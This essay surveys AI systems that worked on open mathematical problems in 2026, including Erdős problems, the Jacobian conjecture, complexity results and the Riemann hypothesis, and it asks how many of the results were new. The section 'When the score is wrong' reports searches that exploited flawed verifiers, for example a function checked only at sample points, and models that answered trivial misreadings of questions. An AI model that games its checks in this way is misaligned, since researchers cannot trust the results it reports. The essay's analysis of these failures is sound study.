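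Its successor, AlphaProof Nexus, dates from May 2026 and is simpler in one respect. The Decoder reports that a general-purpose LLM, Gemini 3.1 Pro, writes the proof steps in Lean and receives Lean's error messages. According to Aarhus University, where one of its authors works, the system can run on its own for hours or days. DeepMind tested it on open questions by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, who left more than a thousand, and it solved nine. *DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus Solves 9 Open Erdős Problems Using Formal Verification* (2026) reports that a basic agent, which only alternated between writing Lean and reading the errors, also solved all nine. That suggests that the results come mostly from a strong LLM and an exact checker, and less from the search machinery around them. The comparison is a little unfair to the full system, though, since the nine problems were already known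 to be within reach.

### Searching in ordinary prose

Most mathematics exists only as prose, and Mathlib lacks many of the definitions that research needs. A system that writes prose can use all of mathematics, but it has no exact verifier, so another run of the LLM has to check its work.

DeepMind's Aletheia, built on Gemini Deep Think, has a generator, a verifier and a reviser. The generator writes a candidate proof, and the verifier checks it. According to *Accelerating Mathematical and Scientific Discovery with Gemini Deep Think* (Luong and Mirrokni, 2026), the system outputs the proof if the verifier finds it correct. If the proof needs small repairs, the reviser makes them and sends it back to the verifier. If it has a critical flaw, the generator starts again. If no proof passes within a set number of attempts, Aletheia reports that it has no solution. It needs to keep only the current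 draft between rounds, so it has no database like FunSearch's.

Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research*, found that the LLM they used noticed flaws it had overlooked once it read the final answer without the reasoning that led to it. They suggest that training may reward confident guesses, or that a long chain of reasoning may act as misleading support and raise the probability the model gives to a false conclusion. *QED* (2026) describes an open-source system whose prover and verifier likewise do not share their working, because sharing it led to circular reasoning.

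The loop helps. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) cites a pipeline of this kind that solved five of the six problems from the 2025 Olympiad, far more than the same LLMs solved without it. Feng and colleagues also ran Deep Think without the loop on 13 Erdős problems that Aletheia had answered correctly. Deep Think solved eight, using about twice as much computing as Aletheia. The comparison favours Aletheia because they chose the problems from its successes.

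But a critic that is right most of the time can still pass more wrong proofs than correct ones. Suppose an LLM finds a correct proof in one attempt out of 100, and the critic passes every correct proof and 5% of the wrong ones. Out of 10,000 attempts, the critic passes 100 correct proofs and 495 wrong ones. If the LLM's success rate doubled, the critic would still pass more than two wrong proofs for each correct one. An exact checker would reject every wrong proof at either success rate.

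Aletheia had a similar record in December 2025. It tried 700 Erdős problems that a public database listed as open, and its verifier passed 212 answers. Mathematicians could grade 200 of these and found 137 fundamentally flawed. The team soon had a much stronger base model, so these proportions are out of date, but the verifier's tendency to pass flawed proofs is built into the design. *QED* did better on a small sample, where its verifier accepted 17 of 214 candidate proofs and experts agreed with all 17. However, even if one in six accepted proofs were wrong, 17 correct proofs in a row would still occur about one time in 22.

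This method doesn't require a laboratory. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* describes how Liam Price, who had dropped out of college, did it by hand with ordinary chatbots. He asked one chatbot for a solution, gave the answer to a fresh chatbot to check, and repeated this until a proof seemed to hold up. He and his friend Kevin Barreto also found that GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, made little headway if they told it that a problem was unsolved. So they worded their prompts to make the problem sound easier than it was, which in effect changed the model's prior. Price couldn't judge the proofs himself. For one problem, Barreto used Aristotle, an AI tool from the startup Harmonic, to certify the proof's logic.

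That last step makes up for much of the weakness of prose, because one system can search in prose while Lean does the final check. *LeanMarathon* (2026) describes a system that translates whole research papers into Lean. It breaks a paper into a plan of lemmas and proves each one in Lean. Given two papers on Erdős problems, one of them based on a result of Aletheia's, it formalised all seven main theorems using 258 lemmas and theorems. Aristotle had failed on both papers after tens of hours.

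### Searching for scientific software

Much of science outside mathematics relies on programs that clean data, make forecasts or calculate quantities, and researchers can often score such programs. Google's Empirical Research Assistance (ERA), described in *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2025), searches for better ones. It starts from a description of the task, a way to score programs and, optionally, a summary of a method from a published paper. The LLM rewrites an existing program, and the system runs the new one and records its score. ERA keeps every version in a tree. When choosing which to rewrite next, it favours versions that have scored well and versions it has explored little, so it can return to an older one when a line of changes stalls. In 16 data-science competitions on Kaggle, ERA beat the best of 1,000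 separate attempts by the same kind of LLM.

Laboratories measure which genes are active in single cells, but their measurements differ for technical reasons. One of ERA's tasks was to write a program that removes those differences without erasing the biological ones. Its best program scored 14% higher than the best published method. A large part of the gain appeared at attempt 429, when a version fed the output of one known method, ComBat, into another. The researchers then tested this kind of recombination deliberately by having ERA combine every pair of 11 methods, and 24 of the 55 hybrids outperformed both of the methods they combined. On forecasts of COVID-19 hospital admissions for a past season, ERA's average error score was 26, against 29 for the combined forecast that US health authorities use.

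The same approach also produced a result in theoretical physics. Cosmic strings are hypothetical, extremely thin relics of the early universe, and loops of them would give off gravitational waves. The power at each frequency depends on an integral over all directions in space:

I(N, α) = ∫ f(e₁) f(e₂) dΩ, where f(t) = [1 − (−1)ᴺ cos(Nπt)] / (1 − t²).

Here N is a whole number that labels the frequency, α describes the shape of the loop, and e₁ and e₂ measure how far a direction points along two fixed axes separated by the angle α. The numerator and denominator both become zero at t = 1 and t = −1, so f stays finite, but standard methods of calculation become unstable there.

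An LLM had already solved part of the problem. In *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), a physicist describes getting a new formula from GPT-5 Pro and calls general α the obvious next step. *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini* (2026) then gave an exact answer with infinitely many terms, but no simple formula for large N.

Brenner, Cohen-Addad and Woodruff (2026), in *Solving an Open Problem in Theoretical Physics using AI-Assisted Discovery*, combined Deep Think with the kind of tree search used in ERA. Each candidate was a formula together with a Python function that calculated it. The system compared the function's output with a precise numerical value of the integral at random settings, and sent any errors back to the LLM. This check eliminated more than 80% of about 600 candidates. When a method worked, the researchers described it in the prompt and told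 the LLM not to use it again, and so collected six different solutions.

Three of the six expand f in powers of t and break down for large N. Two use Legendre polynomials, a standard tool for problems on a sphere, and stay stable. The neatest uses Gegenbauer polynomials. Finding each coefficient in that expansion means multiplying f by 1 − t² and integrating, which cancels the awkward denominator. With further prompting, Deep Think also found a short formula for large N:

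I ≈ (4π / sin²α) × [γ + ln(Nπ sin α) + cos α · ln tan(α/2)],

where γ is Euler's constant, about 0.577.

Brenner and colleagues say that the system solved the problem autonomously, but they also report that a researcher opened a new session with a larger version of Deep Think and gave it the results so far to get the finite form of the Gegenbauer solution. The larger model also corrected a missing factor in the written form of another solution. The numerical check tested the code that went with each formula, so it may have been unable to detect errors in the derivation. Brenner and colleagues do not claim that the integral has deep significance for physics.

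### When the score is wrong

If the score used in a search differs at all from what people want, the search tends to find solutions that exploit the difference. Georgiev and colleagues call this the "cheating phenomenon" and encountered it several times with AlphaEvolve. One cause was that a function had to be non-negative everywhere, but the verifier checked it only at certain points. For example, a verifier that tests a function only at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1 will accept −sin²(10πx), which is zero at all eleven points and negative everywhere between them. Another cause was a verifier that relied on a cheap, unreliable LLM.

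A search can exploit a flaw in its score without the LLM intending it. If one candidate in a million exploits the flaw, a person who tries a hundred ideas will almost certainly never find one, but a search that makes a million attempts will find about one. A more powerful search therefore needs a better score. The loop then makes the problem worse by storing that candidate as its best result and asking the LLM for more programs like it.

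The cosmic-string search had an obvious loophole of this sort, because a program that calculated the integral numerically would have matched the reference value perfectly without solving the problem. The researchers therefore asked for an elegant closed form in the prompt and read the results themselves.

When problems are written in prose, the main weakness is that the model can misread the question. Of Aletheia's 200 marked answers, 63 were technically correct, but 50 of those answered a version of the problem that Erdős had not intended, often a trivial one. Feng and colleagues found that when a question was ambiguous, the model tended to choose the easiest interpretation. Lean would not have caught these misreadings either.

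Researchers who search for software face a milder version of this problem, in which a program fits the data used to score it but fails on other data. Aygün and colleagues therefore ran ERA's search for the gene-activity task on one dataset and reported results on six others. For the COVID-19 forecasts, they chose each model using data from the preceding six weeks and judged it on the weeks that followed.

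The strictest score is not always the best guide for a search, because it may not change when a candidate improves slightly. In one problem given to AlphaEvolve, the goal is to arrange cylinders so that each one touches all the others. Counting the touching cylinders is exact, but the count doesn't change when two cylinders move closer without meeting. Georgiev and colleagues got better results, faster, from a score based on the distances between the cylinders. A system can also combine the two kinds of measure. AlphaProof uses a rough estimate to guide its search and an exact check to decide what to accept.

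## Which open mathematical problems have been solved this way?

In early 2025 a reasonable answer was "none". Cole Wyeth, an AI researcher, wrote on the forum LessWrong that LLMs had never done anything important. He said they had proved no theorem that anybody cared about and had made "precisely zero novel connections or insights in any area of science". Abram Demski, who works on AI alignment, doubted that the number was zero and asked readers for examples. His only example was a rumour about a chemist who was stuck on a synthesis until an LLM suggested a change that worked. The chemist reportedly could find no trace of the idea online.

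The replies offered little evidence of discoveries. One person proposed FunSearch's cap set of 512 points, but another objected that the LLM in that system had only written candidate programs for a larger search. An immunologist had praised an idea from OpenAI's o1-pro, but nobody had tested it. Wyeth said that proving any open conjecture in mathematics would count as a discovery, as long as nobody had made up the conjecture for the purpose. Others were also sceptical. *How much has discovery accelerated?*, by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who said in April 2025 that the models had memorised nearly every known fact without making a single discovery.

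### Two Erdős problems

The first clear case under Wyeth's criterion came on 4 January 2026, when Kevin Barreto and Liam Price used GPT-5.2 Pro to solve Erdős problem 728. The problem concerns factorials, where n! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n. If a + b = n, then a!b! always divides n!, because the quotient counts the ways to choose a things out of n. Erdős asked whether a!b! can still divide n!(a + b − n)! for infinitely many n when a + b exceeds n by a multiple of log n and a and b are each at least a fixed share of n.

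The answer is yes. The proof reduces the question to one about which numbers divide (2m)!/(m!)², then uses a nineteenth-century theorem by Ernst Kummer. According to this theorem, the exponent of a prime p in the factorisation of (2m)!/(m!)² equals the number of carries when one adds m to itself in base p. For example, if m = 3 and p = 2, the binary sum 11 + 11 = 110 involves two carries, and 6!/(3!)² = 20 is divisible by 2² but not by 2³. A counting argument then shows that some values of m produce many carries for every small prime at once.

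Barreto used the proof tool Aristotle to certify the argument. Quanta Magazine reports that nobody could find an earlier proof, which mattered because Barreto had previously announced a solution that turned out to have already been published. Every ingredient of the proof was standard, so problem 728 met Wyeth's criterion but gave little evidence of originality.

Problem 1196, which Erdős posed in 1966, is about primitive sets. A set of whole numbers is primitive if no member divides another, as in {2, 5, 9, 21}. The problem asks how big such a set can be when all its members are large. Size here means the sum of 1/(a log a) over the members a, and the question is whether this sum can exceed 1 by more than an amount that shrinks to zero as the smallest member grows.

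According to Physics World's *AI-led solutions of Erdős problems spark debate over the future of mathematics* (2026), Price gave GPT-5.4 Pro only the statement of the problem, and the model returned a proof of the bound in less than a page. Specialists had always begun by translating the problem into probability theory. *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?* (Castelvecchi, 2026) reports that the model worked with whole numbers throughout, but that its proof still contained a link between numbers and probability, which Terence Tao of the University of California, Los Angeles, pointed out. Jared Duker Lichtman, a Stanford mathematician, compared the proof to a chess opening that nobody had tried because of human taste and convention.

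Barreto had the proof formalised and certified with software from the startup Math, Inc., and in May he and Price published a paper on it with Tao, Lichtman and others. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto, who had been unimpressed by the earlier AI solutions, called this one "reasonably interesting". That is modest praise, but he was comparing it with everything mathematicians do. The proof fits on a page, yet mathematicians had missed it for sixty years, apparently because convention made experts unlikely to think of the right first step.

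### The unit distance problem

Place n points on a plane. How many pairs of them can be exactly one unit apart? Erdős asked this in 1946, and the best arrangements anyone knew came from square grids. On a grid, the distance 5 occurs in 12 directions, because 25 is both 5² + 0² and 3² + 4². If one shrinks the grid until 5 becomes 1, almost every point has 12 partners at unit distance. The distance 65 occurs in 36 directions. With bigger grids and well-chosen distances the number of partners keeps growing, but extremely slowly. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do essentially better, and that the number of pairs never exceeds about

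n^(1 + C/log log n),

where C is a constant. The term C/log log n creeps towards zero as n grows.

On 20 May 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved the conjecture by finding arrangements with more pairs. The grid count uses a little number theory, since it depends on how many ways a number can be written as a sum of two squares. The model used much more advanced tools from algebraic number theory, which studies number systems larger than the whole numbers, such as the numbers a + b√2 with a and b whole. According to Quanta Magazine, nobody had successfully applied these ideas to the problem before.

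Nine mathematicians checked the proof and published comments beside it, along with a streamlined version of the argument. Tim Gowers, a Fields Medal winner, wrote that he would have recommended the proof "without any hesitation" to the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the most selective journals in mathematics. He also wrote that no earlier AI proof came close. Other mathematicians substantially improved the result within weeks.

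Assessments of the result's originality differ. Arul Shankar, a number theorist at Toronto, credited current models with ingenious ideas of their own in a remark that OpenAI included in its announcement. Schneier on Security's *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics—at Least Not Yet* (2026), an August essay, argues that an algebraic number theorist who had deliberately looked for a counterexample would probably have found one. But most people who worked on the problem believed the conjecture and were trying to prove it, and the people with the right tools had no reason to look for a counterexample. Both assessments can be true. The second describes something close to what Don Swanson did with fish oil, except that the model also had to carry out a long and difficult construction after making the connection.

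The proof was also useful. Four mathematicians, including Thomas Bloom, who runs the online database of Erdős problems, soon applied related techniques to the sum-product conjecture. Erdős suspected that no large set of numbers can have both few different sums and few different products when its members are combined in pairs, including each number with itself. For example, {1, 2, 3, 4} has 7 sums and 9 products, while {1, 2, 4, 8} has 10 sums and 7 products. Bloom and his colleagues found sets of real numbers for which both counts grow more slowly with the size of the set than the conjecture predicts. The conjecture is still open for sets of whole numbers.

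### A counterexample that a reader can check

On 19 July 2026, Levent Alpöge, who published the Riemann proof four months later, announced in a one-line social media post that the Jacobian conjecture was false. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) report in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* that he credited his colleague Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and Anthropic's model Claude Fable with the work that led to the answer.

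The conjecture dates from 1939 and concerns polynomial maps, which take a point (x, y, z) to another point whose coordinates are polynomials in x, y and z. The Jacobian determinant of such a map measures how much the map stretches volume near each point. If the determinant is not zero at a point, one can undo the map near that point. The conjecture is that if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, one can undo the whole map with another polynomial map.

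Here is Alpöge's map, which *On the Density of Polynomial Mappings Satisfying the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026) prints in full:

f₁ = (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)

f₂ = y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

f₃ = 2x − 3x²y − x³z

The map has Jacobian determinant −2 everywhere, yet it sends three different points, (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2), to (−1/4, 0, 0). It therefore has no inverse, because an inverse would have to send (−1/4, 0, 0) back to all three points.

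The first point is immediate. For the second, xy = −3/2, so 1 + xy and 4 + 3xy are both −1/2. Then:

f₁ = (−1/8)(13/2) + (9/4)(1/4) = −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4

f₂ = −3/2 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0

f₃ = 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0

The third point works in the same way, with some signs reversed.

The determinant takes more algebra, but one slice of it is easy. On the plane x = 0, the partial derivatives of the three polynomials with respect to x, y and z are:

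f₁: 3yz + 7y³, 8y, 1

f₂: 3z + 12y², 1, 0

f₃: 2, 0, 0

The determinant of this array is −2 for any y and z, because the only nonzero term in its expansion is −(1 × 1 × 2). A computer algebra program quickly confirms the same value for all x. Ramos and colleagues also checked the result formally in Isabelle, a proof checker independent of Lean, and dated their check 20 July. Others posted Lean checks on the same day.

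Finding the map was harder, as Tao explains in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), a post on his blog. The map has degree seven, so its determinant could have degree 18. A polynomial of degree 18 in three variables has 1,329 coefficients besides the constant term, and all of them have to cancel. A general polynomial of degree seven has only 120 coefficients, so three of them give only 360 free choices to meet those 1,329 conditions. Tao therefore thought a brute-force search was very unlikely to succeed.

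The map has a symmetry that makes the cancellation less surprising. Multiplying x by some number λ and dividing y by λ and z by λ² only multiplies each of the three outputs by a fixed power of λ. A map of degree seven with exactly this symmetry has 26 coefficients to choose and 36 conditions to meet. There are still more conditions than coefficients, but a computer can handle a system of that size. As before, the hard part would have been deciding what to search for, which meant guessing that the conjecture was false and then guessing this symmetry among many others.

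Tao also found a way to see why such a map should exist. Multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one gives a cubic. Multiplication takes three different pairs to the cubic (t − 1)(t − 2)(t − 3), since any of its three factors can be the linear one. But a very slight change to the cubic moves its roots only slightly, so it is still clear which root belonged to the linear factor. Multiplication is therefore reversible near each of these pairs but not overall, which is what a counterexample needs.

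The remaining step is to restrict the pairs to a set equivalent to ordinary three-dimensional space. Tao uses a particular slice of the set of pairs. A calculation shows that this works, but he admits he has no fully satisfying geometric explanation for why.

An explanation of the map followed within two days, and generalisations came after that. Gao's *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two* (2026) builds counterexamples in every dimension above two, some of them not obviously equivalent to Alpöge's. The conjecture is still open in two dimensions. Arno van den Essen, who wrote a standard book on the problem in 2000, has since published *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026). In hindsight, the result was within human reach for decades. METR notes that the conjecture was on Stephen Smale's 1998 list of problems for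 the next century, so it had already attracted considerable attention.

### How often attempts succeed

Famous successes don't show how many attempts failed. In Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived*, Tao described the situation in early 2026 as "scattered successes among a big sea of unreported failures". A few teams have published the total number of problems they tried.

DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus attempted the 353 open Erdős problems that people had already written in a formal language. It solved nine. It also attempted 492 conjectures from the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS), a public catalogue of number patterns where contributors often record guesses they cannot prove, and it resolved 44.

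| System and problems | Tried | Succeeded | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aletheia, Erdős problems listed as open | 700 | 4 | 0.6% |
| AlphaProof Nexus, formalised Erdős problems | 353 | 9 | 2.5% |
| AlphaProof Nexus, OEIS conjectures | 492 | 44 | 8.9% |
| AlphaEvolve, constructions and bounds | 67 | 23 | 34% |

The rows measure different things, so the table isn't a ranking. AlphaEvolve's 23 successes are improvements on the best known result, most of them small, while the other rows count problems settled outright. Aletheia's figure leaves out nine problems for which it found existing solutions. The OEIS conjectures vary greatly in difficulty because anyone who spots a pattern in a sequence can propose one.

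A 2.5% success rate is acceptable for a program, though it would be hopeless for a mathematician who spends a year on each problem. DeepMind put the cost at a few hundred dollars per problem. If that means per problem attempted, then at $300 each the whole run cost about $106,000, or nearly $12,000 per solution, which is less than employing a postdoctoral researcher for three months. The 344 problems the program failed to solve took almost no human attention, because Lean rejected the wrong proofs before anyone read them. Aletheia has no such filter, so mathematicians had to sort its answers by hand.

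These rates also apply only to the kinds of problem on the lists, so they are no reason to expect the same agent to solve 2.5% of all open problems. Most Erdős problems belong to number theory, combinatorics or graph theory, where statements are short and models do comparatively well. In May 2026 Bloom told Physics World that as far as he knew AI had done nothing interesting in category theory, a much more abstract field. Selecting only formalised problems narrows the sample further, since people formalise what is easiest to state.

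Newer models have raised the success rates, but nobody has published how many problems were tried to get the most famous results. OpenAI has not said how many conjectures its model tried before the unit distance problem, and no such figure has been published for Claude and the Jacobian conjecture. Solving three famous problems out of a thousand would still be remarkable, but it would be a much lower success rate than three out of three.

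### Autumn 2026

The *Schneier on Security* essay sorted the AI results up to August, including the ten that OpenAI had just released, into two groups. Some were counterexamples to statements that people had been trying to prove, such as the Jacobian conjecture. The rest applied known techniques that experts on those problems had not known about or had not thought to use. None needed an extensive new theory, but the essay predicted, without much confidence in the timing, that this would change "sooner rather than later".

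On 8 September OpenAI announced a solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. The equations describe how fluids flow, and the problem asks whether a smooth flow in three dimensions always stays smooth or can break down. Lance Fortnow, a complexity theorist, wrote on the blog Computational Complexity (2026) that OpenAI had fully formalised its results in Lean. Hours before OpenAI's announcement, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had posted related results that he had obtained with Alpöge, building on a programme begun by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Two groups were therefore working at the same time on an approach that people had already begun. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that on 20 November Buckmaster and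 Alpöge announced a stronger solution than OpenAI's.

The next result was in complexity theory, the study of how much time or memory a computer needs to solve a problem. On 6 October OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, with a formal version in Lean. The conjecture concerns puzzles in which each rule links two variables, so that the value of one determines the value of the other. It states that it is NP-hard to distinguish puzzles in which nearly all the rules can be satisfied at once from puzzles in which hardly any can. A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions are easy to check.

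If true, the conjecture limits how well fast methods can solve many problems, assuming P ≠ NP. For example, suppose someone wants to divide the nodes of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. A method from the 1990s always achieves at least 87.8% of the best possible number. If the conjecture is true, no fast method can guarantee anything better unless P = NP.

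Scott Aaronson (2026) reports in *The Mathocalypse* that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof invents a completely new construction. Of all the expert verdicts on AI proofs in 2026, hers is the hardest to fit into the August essay's two groups. A construction is not a theory, but a specialist who knew the existing tools well did not recognise the proof's central object as one of them.

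OpenAI also proved that L = BPL. L is the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows only as the logarithm of the input's length. BPL is the class it can solve with the same order of memory if it may also flip coins and occasionally give a wrong answer. The theorem means that any problem in BPL can also be solved without coin flips, using the same order of memory.

Three weeks later, on 26 October, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hypothesis is about 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether n true-or-false variables can be set so that a list of conditions, each involving three of them, all hold. Trying every setting takes 2ⁿ steps. Better methods had reduced the base to about 1.3, but the hypothesis held that the running time of any method must multiply by at least some fixed factor with each extra variable. The new algorithm's running time grows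 more slowly than (1 + ε)ⁿ for every positive ε.

*A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that an internal Claude model found the core of such an algorithm on 16 October with no human input. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic had therefore independently refuted the exponential time hypothesis. According to Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), OpenAI's version came with a Lean proof, and researchers posted simpler proofs within days. The speed of these simplifications suggests that the essential idea was small and that people had missed it partly because they believed the hypothesis. Many results showing that other problems are hard assumed the hypothesis or a stronger version of it, and those results have lost that support.

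On 23 November Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI proofs that VP ≠ VNP, a question from the late 1970s. It concerns two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. For a table with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For larger tables both are sums of the same products, and only the signs differ. The signs in the determinant allow shortcuts, so a computer can find it for a table with a hundred rows in about a million steps, though the full formula has more than 10¹⁵⁷ terms. The theorem is that the permanent has no comparable shortcut that uses only a polynomial number of additions and multiplications. Both proofs have versions in Lean. Fortnow, in *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), called it the most important result of the year in computational complexity, "for now".

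VP ≠ VNP is an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP, the subject of the most famous question in the field. Proving it doesn't settle P versus NP, because computers can do more than add and multiply. For example, they can look at individual bits. Refuting the Exponential Time Hypothesis doesn't settle the question either, because a running time can grow more slowly than every exponential and still much faster than every polynomial. P versus NP was still open on 3 December, according to Quanta Magazine's report on the two VP ≠ VNP proofs. Aaronson wrote in late November that he now felt a proof of P ≠ NP was not far off. Fortnow saw no promising approach and did not expect a proof in his lifetime, from people or machines.

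### The Riemann hypothesis

The first attempt with Claude did not prove the hypothesis, but it produced a new result on the distribution of prime numbers. METR reports that Jarred Sumner, an Anthropic employee who is not a mathematician, asked the model in the summer of 2026 to "take a real stab" at the hypothesis and left every mathematical choice to it. According to Anthropic, Claude offered to write the result up and recommended that a number theorist check it. Alpöge and his colleague Ralph Furman checked it, and Claude and another colleague formalised it in Lean. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* called the result a major advance in the subject but said the hypothesis was no closer to a proof than a week before.

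That judgement was sound on the evidence available in August, but it was out of date three months later. The second attempt was a collaboration. By Alpöge's account, he began in early October with ideas from a simpler setting and steered the work towards the right analogue for the primes, but near the end Claude moved ahead of him in an area where he has little expertise.

The starting point was an argument by Sergei Stepanov for a different kind of number system, in which a version of the Riemann hypothesis had long been a theorem. To bound the number of points in a certain set, Stepanov built a polynomial that vanishes several times over at each point. A polynomial of degree 100 has at most 100 zeros, counting repeats, so if it vanishes five times over at each point, the set has at most 20 points. A polynomial of the same degree that vanishes more times at each point gives a better bound.

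Vanishing several times over means that the derivatives vanish too, and there is no obvious way to take the derivative of a whole number. This had prevented Stepanov's method from being applied to the original hypothesis. Claude proposed getting the same effect from a chain of theta lifts, a standard device for carrying a highly symmetric function from one group of symmetries to another. Each link in the chain stands in for one more order of vanishing, and Claude suggested a chain of about √X links for primes up to X.

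*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an online atlas of the Lean code, divides the rest into three steps:

1. The chains give an upper bound on a weighted count of the primes, compared with its expected value. The excess never rises above roughly √x anywhere in certain very long ranges of x, and there are such ranges as far out as one likes.
2. Each zero of the zeta function adds a wave to that count, and the further to the right a zero lies, the faster its wave grows. A zero to the right of the critical line would eventually break the bound, so there are none.
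3. The zeros are symmetric about the line. If none lies to its right, none lies to its left.

The last two steps use analysis that number theorists know well. All the difficulty is in the first, which also draws on Galois representations and other established parts of modern number theory. As with the unit distance proof, but on a much larger scale, most of the tools were known and the proof depended on seeing that they could be used here. Yet chaining the lifts to imitate multiplicity seems to go beyond applying known tools. When the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof, they looked forward to mathematicians explaining its "new ideas".

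In *Initial Thoughts on RH*, the number theorist who blogs as Persiflage (2026) wondered how much of Alpöge's run of results came from his skill with AI systems and how much from his access to better models and more computing, and guessed some of both. The two attempts offer a crude comparison. An open-ended request from a non-mathematician led to a good theorem on a related problem, while weeks of steering by a specialist led to the hypothesis itself. But the model may also have improved between August and October, so the comparison can't isolate the specialist's effect.

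The proof also covers the generalised Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of the zeta function that describe how primes are distributed by remainder, such as those that leave 1 or 3 when divided by 4. In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Sutherland (2026) compiled all 175,187 files without an error and found that the main theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the checks separately.

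Mathematicians knew within a day that the Riemann hypothesis is true, but writing an explanation of why that a person can follow from beginning to end is taking longer. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) is a guide for human readers, written with the help of three AI systems. The 265-page version of 22 November reduces the hypothesis to a single inequality, and that inequality to thirteen statements in classical language, for which it still relies on the Lean code. A shortened Lean proof followed on 25 November.

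## How many of the results were already in the literature?

AI results can look newer than they are for three reasons, all of which have occurred. The answer may have been published long ago and forgotten. The answer may be new, but the step that made it possible may already be in print. Or the problem may have stayed open only because hardly anyone had worked on it. In one large survey of the Erdős problems, many of which are obscure, most of the correct answers turned out to be old. With the famous theorems of 2026, people have argued about who first had the key steps, not about whether somebody had already proved the theorem.

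### Forgotten answers

An Erdős problem listed as open on Thomas Bloom's website may already have a published solution. According to *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5*, "open" means roughly that at least one professional mathematician searched the internet for a solution and did not find one. Erdős wrote more than 1,500 papers and left his questions in many different places, so a search can easily miss something.

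In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's vice president of science, announced that GPT-5 had solved ten of these problems. Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation" because the model had only found papers he did not know about (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Weil deleted his post. The searches were still useful, as mathematicians working with GPT-5 also found published partial progress on ten other problems and corrected a misprint in the statement of another.

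Two months later Kevin Barreto and Liam Price made a similar mistake. Early on Christmas morning Barreto posted a proof of Erdős problem 333, which concerns sums of sets of whole numbers. He wrote that, as far as he and Price knew, this was the first Erdős problem an LLM had solved on its own before any person had. A few hours later another user pointed out that Erdős had settled the question in a 1977 paper. According to Quanta Magazine, Barreto admitted that he had now made this mistake twice and asked the site's members to search the literature more carefully.

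DeepMind's Aletheia had already found the earlier solution to problem 333 that month, during its run through the 700 problems then listed as open. After mathematicians threw out the wrong answers and the answers to misread questions, 13 remained. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) lists five of these as new and eight as already published. Quanta Magazine gives the later count as four new and nine already published, or about 70% of the correct answers.

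Aletheia pointed to the published solution for five of the eight. For the other three, it wrote a proof and people later found an earlier one. Problem 397 was nearly the same as a question from the 2012 test that selected China's team for the International Mathematical Olympiad. The answer to problem 1089 was an offhand remark in a 1981 paper, whose authors seem not to have realised that they had solved an Erdős problem. Feng and colleagues read Aletheia's reasoning logs for these three and found no sign that it had taken its proofs from the published ones. They could not rule out that the solutions were in the model's training data, a risk they call "subconscious plagiarism".

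The researchers spent longer searching the literature than checking the proofs. They once counted nine solutions as new, but the number fell to five as they and outside experts found more old papers. Their experts judged that none of the five was enough for a research paper and that some were at the level of exercises for graduate students. The researchers also suspect that people found the remaining solutions years ago but never published them because they seemed too minor. That would explain why rediscovery is common here but rare among human mathematicians, who seldom announce such small results.

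The pattern extends beyond Aletheia. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey, counts about 25 cases in which an AI solved an Erdős problem with little human help and someone later found comparable published work. In about 38 more cases, people already knew of comparable work. Barreto, one of Feng's co-authors, says the GPT-5.2 proofs he helped produce, including the one for problem 728, closely follow earlier human arguments. The mathematician Carl Pomerance had published much of the method for problem 728, though not the answer.

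### Problems with no published answer

One way to rule out forgotten answers is to use problems whose answers have never been public. In February 2026, eleven mathematicians did this in *First Proof* (2026). They chose ten lemmas from their own unreleased papers, put the answers online in encrypted form, and gave anybody a week to try the lemmas.

Howlett (2026), in *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*, reports that Aletheia seemed to solve six problems and OpenAI's model five, and that together they may have solved eight. The best public models had solved only two in the team's own tests, and outside groups solved one more with systems built from public models. Nobody graded the entries formally, and OpenAI acknowledged that for some problems people had picked the best of a few attempts to submit. Daniel Litt complained that the models had also produced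 thousands of pages of garbage.

The organisers ran the second round themselves, giving four AI systems ten new problems and 24 hours, with no human help (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026, *First Proof Second Batch*). About 30 expert referees judged the answers without knowing which system had written them. Together the four systems solved seven of the ten problems, and the best single system solved six (Castelvecchi, 2026, *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test*).

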